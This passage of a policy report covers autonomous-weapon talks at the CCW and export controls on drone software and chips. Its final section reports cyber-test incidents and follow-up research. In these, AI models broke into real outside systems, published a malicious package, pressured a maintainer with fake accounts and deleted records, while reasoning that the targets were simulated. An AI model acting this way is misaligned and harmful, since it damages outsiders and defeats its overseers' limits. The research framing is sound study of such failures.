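### From the first talks to November 2026

The members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and it also needs consensus. In December 2021 the members agreed only to keep talking, not to negotiate a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting possible rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

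The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft, called the rolling text. By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the CCW's membership.

The group adopted its final report by consensus that month, after a last session that ran into the night. According to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not reflect all the progress,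 but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but its supporters kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m.

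The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Members will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". It is at least a small step, because the new mandate covers a whole instrument rather than only elements of one. But Russia or the United States can still veto the result.

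### What the main parties want

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, it said that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

The United States also prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, but it wants to work out in more detail how existing law applies. It praised the report's paragraphs on human control and proposed technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

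Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argue that governments did not design the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Austria added that without common rules, each country would follow its own interpretation.

China's position is in between. It supports developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, which, among other features, can't be stopped once they start and learn in ways beyond human expectations. Nobody could stop the Zaporizhzhia drone once it started, but nothing suggests it learned in that way.

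Ukraine was not one of the seven leading states. It officially keeps people involved in the decision to attack, but it has tested a fully autonomous system. It also has an obvious reason to avoid limits that Russia rejects, since accepting them would restrict its forces but not Russia's.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has no vote, but governments take its views on the laws of war seriously. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a binding treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also wants to keep the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

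### The definition and the prohibitions

The expert group's draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A weapon still meets this definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target.

On 4 September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch explained his reading of the final definition, according to another unofficial United Nations transcript. He said that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose, and that it covers a weapon whose operators choose a category of targets and whose software decides which objects in that category to attack. He distinguished such a category from "a specific group of targets" that the operators have determined themselves, such as a particular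 enemy formation.

On this reading, a drone that looks for propane tanks is an autonomous weapon. Russia could object that its operators had chosen a specific group, the tanks at one petrol station, but this objection is weak because the software still had to select which object to hit.

The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason. It also prohibits attacks on civilians and the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Most of this restates existing law. The adopted report keeps the combination of prohibitions and regulation, but France said it omits, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission, reviews of modified systems and practical steps on accountability. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates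 no new legal obligations.

### What human control means

Nearly everyone in the talks agrees that people should control autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what that involves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy asks only for "appropriate" human judgment, while France wants a person to stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots demands "meaningful human control" and argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be properly accountable without it. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the final wording is "control and human judgment". Greece accepted this wording because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

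Operators can control a weapon before launch by choosing where it goes, what it may attack and for how long. They can also control it after launch if they can see what it is about to hit and stop it. A landmine shows how much is lost without this later control, because the soldier who lays it decides where it goes but cannot control who steps on it.

Having a person in the loop does not guarantee control either. An Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target Lavender picked still intervened, so a system like Lavender falls outside the draft's definition of autonomous weapons. Yet that officer may have had less control than a crew that sends an autonomous drone to search an empty field for tanks. The draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons.

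### A drone that loses contact

If jamming cuts the link after a pilot has picked a target, a person has still made the choice. The hard case is a drone that goes on to choose a target by itself. The December draft had the most detailed requirements for human control, and several of them would still work without a link:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it would mean for a drone without a link |
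|---|---|
| Users can adequately anticipate and control its effects | They can choose a place and time, but can't see who is there at impact |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks | Operators can set these limits before launch |
| No significant change to the mission without human intervention | The software has to keep to the instructions it had at launch |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | The drone needs a mechanism on board, such as a timer |
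| Attacks only on military objects | It could not hunt for propane tanks at an ordinary petrol station |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the legal scholar who questioned whether anyone had intended the Zaporizhzhia deaths, argues that the adopted report leaves a gap here. Once a drone loses contact, only what its operators did before launch can count as human control. The operators trained the software to recognise a category of target but never saw the actual one, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz expects them to escape blame for unlawful strikes.

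One reply is that people can exercise control in advance. In den Bosch raised this possibility during earlier consultations, described in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, and Italy understands the adopted report to allow control "directly or indirectly". An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, but is still responsible for where it fires. This is a good answer for a drone that searches an empty stretch of front for ten minutes, but a much weaker one over a city, where people may walk up to the target after launch. An artillery crew also chooses the point of impact, whereas the drone's operators leave that choice to software.

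A stricter rule could require a drone to abandon its attack if it loses contact before a person has picked the target. That would close the gap, but an enemy could then stop every such drone by jamming it, so states at war would probably refuse the rule.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

According to Human Rights Watch (2025), a court may struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable behaviour of an autonomous weapon that the operator can't understand, and victims face serious legal hurdles if they sue the programmers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the 2026 report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

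Existing law already covers part of the accountability gap. A state is responsible for unlawful attacks by its armed forces whether or not a court can convict anyone, and a commander who deliberately sends a drone to attack a civilian object can face prosecution. The gap is widest when software makes an error that no individual could have foreseen. The December draft affirms that people and states can't transfer their responsibility to machines, which rules out blaming the machine but doesn't establish who, if anyone, is guilty. Its requirement that states investigate incidents would be more useful, provided that the drone leaves records to examine.

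### Rules on use and rules on spread

Almost all of the expert group's work concerns how armies use autonomous weapons. Under the December draft, states would also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, but only those that cannot be used lawfully, and very few weapons fit that description. An army could lawfully use a drone that searches for tanks on a battlefield empty of civilians, so a state could sell it. The buyer could then retrain the software to look for something else.

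The draft has no specific rule on copying software, stealing it or reading it from a captured drone, which are the ways autonomy can spread most cheaply. It also has no separate rule on supplying armed groups. Humanitarian law already binds these groups when they take part in an armed conflict, and the draft would require states to suppress violations on their territory. But groups that ignore the existing ban on attacking civilians are unlikely to obey a new rule.

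The ICRC warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or modify weapons designed to attack people, and that police forces might use them too. A ban on developing such weapons would limit proliferation more directly than rules on their use, because there would be fewer finished systems to sell, steal or copy. It would do less to stop groups that build their own from civilian parts.

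### Checking a software setting

Arms control inspectors usually count or measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for working out what a neural network does by examining its internal parts are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between hostile states.

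Autonomy is even harder to inspect than a warhead because it can be a software setting. A drone may wait for a pilot to choose a target in the morning and choose its own in the afternoon, with the same camera and minicomputer. An inspector who examined the code would learn only what was installed that day. The definition helps a little as In den Bosch reads it, since a drone capable of choosing targets counts even with that function switched off. But inspectors would still need access to the software, and Türkiye stated for the record that the report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

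Investigators can sometimes find evidence after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but an army that expected an investigation could encrypt its software. States could also agree to keep tamper-resistant records of who selected each target. These records would help an honest army show that it had followed the rules, but they would not help investigators detect a drone that kept none.

A rule can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspections, yet armies have not made blinding lasers a normal weapon. States would be more tempted to cheat on a rule about autonomous drones, because these offer a large advantage wherever jamming is heavy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also discusses confidence-building measures, in which states reduce suspicion by sharing information without accepting limits.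 These measures are more realistic in the near term, but they depend on what each state chooses to reveal.

### A ban, regulation or existing law

The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which software could avoid a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A ban would also be easier to apply than a rule that requires judging each battlefield separately. Opponents can reply that some areas contain only enemy soldiers, as the site of the Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut apparently did, and that an army under attack will not give up an effective weapon just because others might misuse it.

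Regulation would limit autonomous weapons to situations where they are less likely to kill the wrong people. The ICRC illustrates why the type of target matters with a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during that trip but a civilian vehicle again by the time a drone finds it, whereas a tank remains a military object throughout. An earlier draft included a restriction based on this distinction, but the group had removed it by the summer of 2026. It was one of the most useful provisions because it would have ruled out propane tanks as targets without requiring the software to understand anything about bystanders.

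Those who rely on existing law can point out that it already prohibits attacks on civilian objects. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was a civilian object, the strike on it was unlawful without a new treaty, and a state that broke the old rule might well break a new one. This argument is strong for Russia but less convincing for the many states that try to follow the law and disagree about what it requires of a weapon that picks its own targets. Specific limits on area, duration and targets would settle questions for those states that the general rules leave open.

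Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate hides how much states may already agree on. The consensus on a definition supports this, but the fight over the word "negotiate" shows that states still disagree seriously.

### Other routes

States that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW so that no opponent would have a veto. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The group in favor is already large, with 98 states halfway through the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

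The drawback is that the biggest military powers could stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the work between several forums. A treaty without the major powers might not change how Russia fights, but it could still limit proliferation by stopping its members from making or selling these weapons.

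The United Nations General Assembly votes by majority, so no country can veto its resolutions, but they do not bind states. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution urging the CCW to complete its draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) reports that one of the Assembly's committees adopted another resolution on 30 October 2026, which provides for talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty that has been blocked in consensus talks, as it did in 2013 when it passed the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had stopped it.

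Voluntary declarations are quicker to agree on and can cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. The main series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in 2023. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed its 2024 document, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next one. Support fell even though the declarations are not binding, which suggests that the CCW's consensus rule is not the only obstacle to agreement.

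## Export controls on specialised software and small chips

The rules under discussion in Geneva mostly concern how armies use autonomous weapons, so slowing the weapons' spread falls largely to export controls. These are national laws that require a company to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. As with managed access to biological models, someone checks the recipient first, but here it is a government.

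### The American imagery rule of 2020

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department began to require export licences for one narrow kind of AI. The rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), applied to certain programs that train a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as satellite photographs. A program needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

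- It let the user mark objects such as vehicles or houses on screen, to collect examples of what to find and what to ignore.
- It adjusted the examples of the object to a common scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network on the examples.
- It used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotation.

Rotation matters because a lorry seen from above can point in any direction.

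Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada, and the only other exemption was for certain shipments by or to the US government. The bureau reviewed applications case by case. It justified the control by saying that the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy might require the control.

The definition is easy to avoid. A command-line program with no tool for marking objects on screen could train the same network without a licence. The definition also doesn't cover a finished network copied on its own, because it trains nothing, and a drone needs to carry only the finished network. The rule therefore probably wouldn't have covered the recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia drone, even if an American company had written it.

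The bureau did not explain why it made the rule so narrow. One likely reason is that similar software helps people map floods and count crops, so a broad definition would have covered a lot of civilian work. *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, found no direct tie between the rule and the bureau's wider effort to control "emerging technologies". The rule looks more like a response to a specific product than the start of a general policy on AI.

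The control was also temporary, because the bureau used a holding category that lasts a year, though it extended the control to January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). The bureau can extend such a control only if the United States proposes it to other governments. Software that leaves the holding category without a permanent listing moves to a residual class and needs no licence for most destinations.

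### What the international lists cover

The bureau planned to take its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987, does the same for missiles, larger drones and their parts. Members of both groups issue their own licences and change the lists by consensus. Russia belongs to both, so it could have vetoed the American proposal.

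China belongs to neither group, but new drone controls from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) use some of the same thresholds.

| List | Main thresholds for drones |
|---|---|
| MTCR, strictest category | Range of at least 300 km with a payload of at least 500 kg |
| MTCR, second category | Range of at least 300 km with any payload |
| Wassenaar, dual-use list | Flies beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if it can also take off and fly stably in gusts of 46 km/h |
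| China, from 18 November 2026 | The same as Wassenaar, but with three hours in place of one, and a separate entry for ranges of at least 300 km |

A quadcopter that flies for 25 minutes falls below all these thresholds. Wassenaar's munitions list also covers drones of any size built for military use, along with software specially designed for them, so a finished attack drone needs an export licence in any member state that applies the list. The gap is in civilian drones, computers and software that the buyer adapts after delivery.

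Both groups also exclude software in the public domain, which roughly means software that anyone may pass on. American law has a similar exemption. Anyone can download the free autopilot program ArduPilot, or a network that already recognises people and vehicles, without government permission. Joseph Redmon, who created the widely used YOLO family of recognition networks, stopped this kind of research in 2020 because of its military uses and effects on privacy. YOLO remained available, and other people kept improving it.

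The exemption has good reasons behind it, since a licence can't recall a file that is already on thousands of computers, and scientists need to publish. Wassenaar's members learned how easily a software control can cover too much after they listed some software connected with hacking tools in 2013. Security researchers complained that the wording also covered the tools they used to find and fix weaknesses. After many of them objected to an American draft in 2015, the bureau abandoned it, and Wassenaar's members narrowed the wording in 2017. This experience may be another reason for the tight definition in the imagery rule.

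But the exemption also means that a developer who can't get a licence to sell a program to one foreign buyer may be able to give it to everyone.

### How a small computer reaches Russia

The Jetson Orin module that investigators found in Zaporizhzhia is too weak for the main American controls on AI chips. These controls rate a chip largely by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

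Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion operations a second for the most powerful Jetson Orin module, using 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. The shortcut roughly doubles the speed, but it is excluded from total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, so the module's TPP is about 137.5 × 8 = 1,100. Under the thresholds the United States set in October 2023, no chip with a TPP below 1,600 counted as advanced, and most needed at least 2,400. The modules that sell for a few hundred dollars have TPPs well below 1,100.

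Companies can ship Nvidia's Jetson Orin to most countries without a licence. Russia is an exception, because since 2022 the United States and its allies have restricted even ordinary electronics bound for it. Nvidia stopped selling there that year, which left Russian drone makers to buy from resellers.

Other manufacturers build Nvidia's Jetson Orin module into their own products, which makes it harder to track. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose computer came from the Chinese company Leetop and contained a Jetson Orin. Nvidia may know which distributor bought a module, but not who bought the finished computer two or three sales later.

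Western governments have responded with a shared list of about 50 categories of goods that Russian weapons makers particularly need, including processors. Customs officers and banks use it to look for suspicious orders. The United States and the European Union have also sanctioned trading companies in third countries, and since 2024 the EU has required exporters of certain goods to forbid resale to Russia in their contracts. These measures work best against large or repeated orders, because an order of ten modules for drones looks much like an order of ten for a robotics club.

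Investigators can measure diversion by taking captured weapons apart. In 2022 RUSI, the British defence institute, identified at least 450 foreign-made components, many of them ordinary commercial electronics, in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, estimated in 2024 that Russia's imports of goods it needed on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion.

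Captured components can't show what the controls stopped, and some of the parts RUSI found had reached Russia before the 2022 restrictions. The module in the Russian cruise missile is better evidence that parts got through, because it dates from after the restrictions.

### The American rule on remote access

The newest American controls focus on large data centres, while small modules pass through resellers. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply such chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a TPP of 12 million, combined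 across data centres that operate as one.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so it would take roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Developers can train a network to recognise a few types of object on a single good graphics card, and a drone needs only one small module to run it. The rule would almost certainly not affect either step, and it was not meant to, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to protect access to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers".

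The same rule formally abolished an earlier control on AI model weights, which the government had decided in May 2025 not to enforce. That control would not have covered narrow weapons software either, because it applied only to unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

The new rule could still affect narrow weapons indirectly. General models help people write drone software, and a Chinese developer with less computing power may take longer to produce a better model. But the rule will do nothing about the Chinese model Kimi K3, because its weights are already public.

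### China's draft list

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies, including sales of patents and licences for foreign use.

Much of the draft concerns powerful general systems. Rong (2026) reports in *China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World* that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best. Technology that is already public is exempt. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, but Rong expects the exemption to cover its open version.

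Some entries in China's draft export control list concern narrow tasks. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of voiceprint recognition. This technology could help an army identify people from intercepted calls. The draft would also ban the export of AI that writes and mutates malicious code. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻, a commerce ministry spokesperson warns of the harm that could result if non-state groups obtained such tools.

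The draft would also ban the export of high-performance AI agents built mainly for defence, and restrict fast decision-making systems that meet three conditions at once. A drone that hunts for propane tanks would probably fail all three, but software that commands a swarm might not:

| Condition, as Rong describes it | One drone that looks for propane tanks | Software that commands 20 drones |
|---|---|---|
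| Plans at least 20 steps ahead or runs at least 10 agents at once | No | Yes, if each drone counts as an agent |
| Controls at least 10 units and decides within 200 milliseconds | No | Yes, if it is fast enough |
| Beats 90% of people on a standard game benchmark | Unlikely, since it plays no game | Only if someone tests it on one |

The last condition fits computer games better than war. Rong points out that Chinese programs for games such as StarCraft II already outplay 99% of top professionals, so the technology behind them could need a licence while a crude but deadly drone program would not. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the draft also leaves out products made with the listed technologies and light versions of restricted models that run on a user's own device.

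### China's drone controls

China's separate drone notice comes much closer to covering narrow military systems. From 18 November 2026, the Ministry of Commerce requires a licence for autopilots specially designed for drones, and for radio equipment that lets one station control more than ten of the listed drones. It also covers software specially designed for those drones, as well as technology for swarm control, jam-resistant navigation, and matching the ground below to stored terrain images of the kind the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia carried.

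The software and navigation entries still apply only to drones over the thresholds for endurance, range or spraying equipment, and they don't cover general-purpose minicomputers, which aren't classed as autopilots. For drones with an endurance between 30 minutes and three hours, exporters can register each shipment instead of applying for a full licence. But the notice requires exporters to give customs the specifications of goods that fall just short of a threshold, which should make it harder to relabel a controlled part as an uncontrolled one. China makes most of the world's small civilian drones and, according to Ukraine, is the main route for foreign components in Russian weapons. Strict enforcement at Chinese ports could therefore matter more for attack drones than any American rule on advanced chips.

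It is uncertain whether China will enforce the controls with that aim, since governments also use such controls in trade disputes. In August 2026 China tightened controls on exports of drone-related goods to the United States in retaliation for American restrictions, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a Japanese analysis. An earlier Chinese control on narrow AI followed the same pattern, although nobody had suggested that the software it covered could guide a missile. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* says that in August 2020 China restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against the owner of TikTok.

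### Cost, delay and substitution

The best evidence that export controls have some effect on Russia comes from prices. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods shipped elsewhere. An 87% rise would take the price of a $300 module to $561. Equipping 10,000 drones with one each would then cost an extra $2.6 million, which an army at war can easily afford. The same percentage rise is a greater burden for machine tools and other expensive equipment.

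The delay caused by export controls is hard to measure. A factory may lose weeks looking for a new supplier, but nobody has published a good estimate for small AI modules. Buyers can switch to another company's module, since several Chinese firms make small computers that can run image recognition. Moving the software to a different chip takes some engineering work, but general-purpose AI models are making that work easier.

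Controls on small modules also affect the wrong buyers most. A state that wants tens of thousands of modules has to place large orders, which investigators can notice, but its money and front companies can help it evade the controls. An armed group may need only a dozen, few enough to buy from ordinary shops. A worldwide licence requirement would slow such a group a little, but it would also delay students, farmers and hospitals that use the same module. Strict controls are easier to justify for complete autopilots and targeting programs, which have fewer civilian users and save a buyer more work.

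The thresholds measure speed, endurance, accuracy or computing power, not whether a system responds to the harm it might do. A drone that checked for bystanders and broke off its attack if it found any would need more capable software, and perhaps a more powerful chip, than one that looked only for propane tanks. It could therefore need a licence when the more dangerous drone did not.

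## What the cases share, and how the risk compares with that of general AI

The six kinds of system have little in common beyond a narrow task and a poor grasp of what follows from it.

| System | What it does | What it cannot represent | How it spreads | Where the harm came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | Find and strike a type of object or person | Whether bystanders would die | Bought parts, copied or stolen software, code written with general models | Mostly intent |
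| Targeting software | Rates people or buildings as possible targets | Who else a strike would kill | Sales, and rebuilding by states with surveillance data | Mostly intent |
| Chemistry and biology models | Design molecules, proteins and genomes | What someone does with a design | Free downloads | No known attack; the main fear is intent |
| Trading algorithms | Buy and sell by rule or for profit | Their combined effect on a market | Firms build similar programs independently | Missing grasp in 2010, a basic fault at Knight |
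| Driverless cars | Carry passengers on approved streets | Harm to people they fail to perceive | One company enlarges its own fleet | Missing grasp, after an error of perception |
| Missile warning and air defence | Detect threats and sometimes fire | What a false alarm would set off | Official sales | Errors at the task itself, which nobody intended |

The systems differ most in who can copy them. Anyone can download an open protein model, and an engineer can read a drone's recognition software off a captured minicomputer. A copy of Lavender would be nearly useless without data on the population it would rate, and a copy of Patriot's software can't shoot anything down without radars and missiles.

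Waymo can update its whole fleet and an exchange can halt trading, but nobody can recall software that others have stolen or downloaded.

The cases fit poorly with the idea that narrow AI is a danger of its own. Harm came most clearly from a system's failure to grasp consequences in the Cruise collision and the flash crash, where companies and regulators could repair or stop the systems afterwards. The systems that strangers can copy most freely are dangerous mainly because some people want to kill. Autonomous drones come closest to combining proliferation with a lack of understanding, since a new holder could launch one in a place where the software can't tell soldiers from residents.

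### The landmine objection

A landmine has no model of the world. Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaigners for a mine ban, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose status was known. Autonomous drones have no comparable record of casualties, which raises the question of what AI adds to the risk.

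A weapon can be safer if it is better at its task. Recognition software can often distinguish a tank from a tractor, which an anti-vehicle mine can't do. A drone's battery also runs out, whereas a mine may kill a farmer decades after the war. If armies replaced every mine with a drone that attacked only tanks, they would probably kill fewer civilians.

However, people seldom give a more capable machine the same job. They give it work that they would not trust to a device as simple as a landmine, such as driving a taxi or choosing whose house to bomb. A person used to do that work and could notice consequences outside the task. The machine's lack of understanding did no harm in these jobs while it was too incompetent to replace that person.

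A more accurate system can therefore do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts working by hand choose 100 targets a year and get 10% of them wrong, or 10 targets. Software that halves the error rate but chooses 10,000 targets gets 500 wrong. It would need an error rate of 0.1% to get only 10 wrong.

Competence also extends a weapon's reach. Unlike a mine, which harms people only where somebody laid it, a drone can fly to a city and search for a target.

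Mines have also spread, and armed groups make their own, so the spread of narrow AI adds less to the risk than one might think. Unlike mines, copies of software cost almost nothing and share the same errors. Each attack still uses up a drone and its explosives, so cheap copying removes only part of the cost.

The objection still leaves a narrower claim, that a failure to grasp consequences adds harm when the machine replaces someone who understood them and would have acted on that understanding. An attentive driver would have stopped after hitting the woman in San Francisco, and Waddell & Reed's earlier sale had taken price into account. But the failure adds little harm when a drone replaces an artillery shell, or when the people in charge have already accepted the deaths, as the Israeli officers described.

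### General models that attacked real systems

Narrow AI may be risky because it doesn't understand enough, but results from 2026 give little hope that systems that understand more are safer. Those results come from general AI models, which can describe in detail what an attack would do to its victims.

Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's public products.

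In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

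In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the target as a real company, but mistakenly treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the systems were real, but it continued the attack in most later reruns.

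The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, after deliberately giving the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

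For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the episode without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. The researchers cut off the original run just before the attack and added to the summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

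After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is close to the test for grasp of consequences, which requires a system both to represent an effect and to respond to it. The Zaporizhzhia drone did neither. Mythos 5 could describe the harm, so it had some representation of it, but in these replays that did not change what it did.

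Understanding alone therefore does not make a system safe, and it can make a careless one more dangerous by helping it get around obstacles. A drone that can't find its target crashes or aborts its mission, but when Mythos 5 couldn't get a phone number to register an email address, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

The result has limits. In Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 stood down when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In AISI's replays, an explicit prohibition reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%, while information about harm did not reduce it. Prohibitions seem to have influenced these models more than information about harm did.

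Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, though it was clear in only three when they simply asked whether the maintainer was real. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or fewer.

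The newer Claude models were among those with low rates, but their reasoning mentioned far more often that the exercise might be a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). They might behave worse when nothing suggests a test. GPT-6 Astra might behave better than its rate suggests, since its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time.

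Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue the task, regardless of the evidence. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

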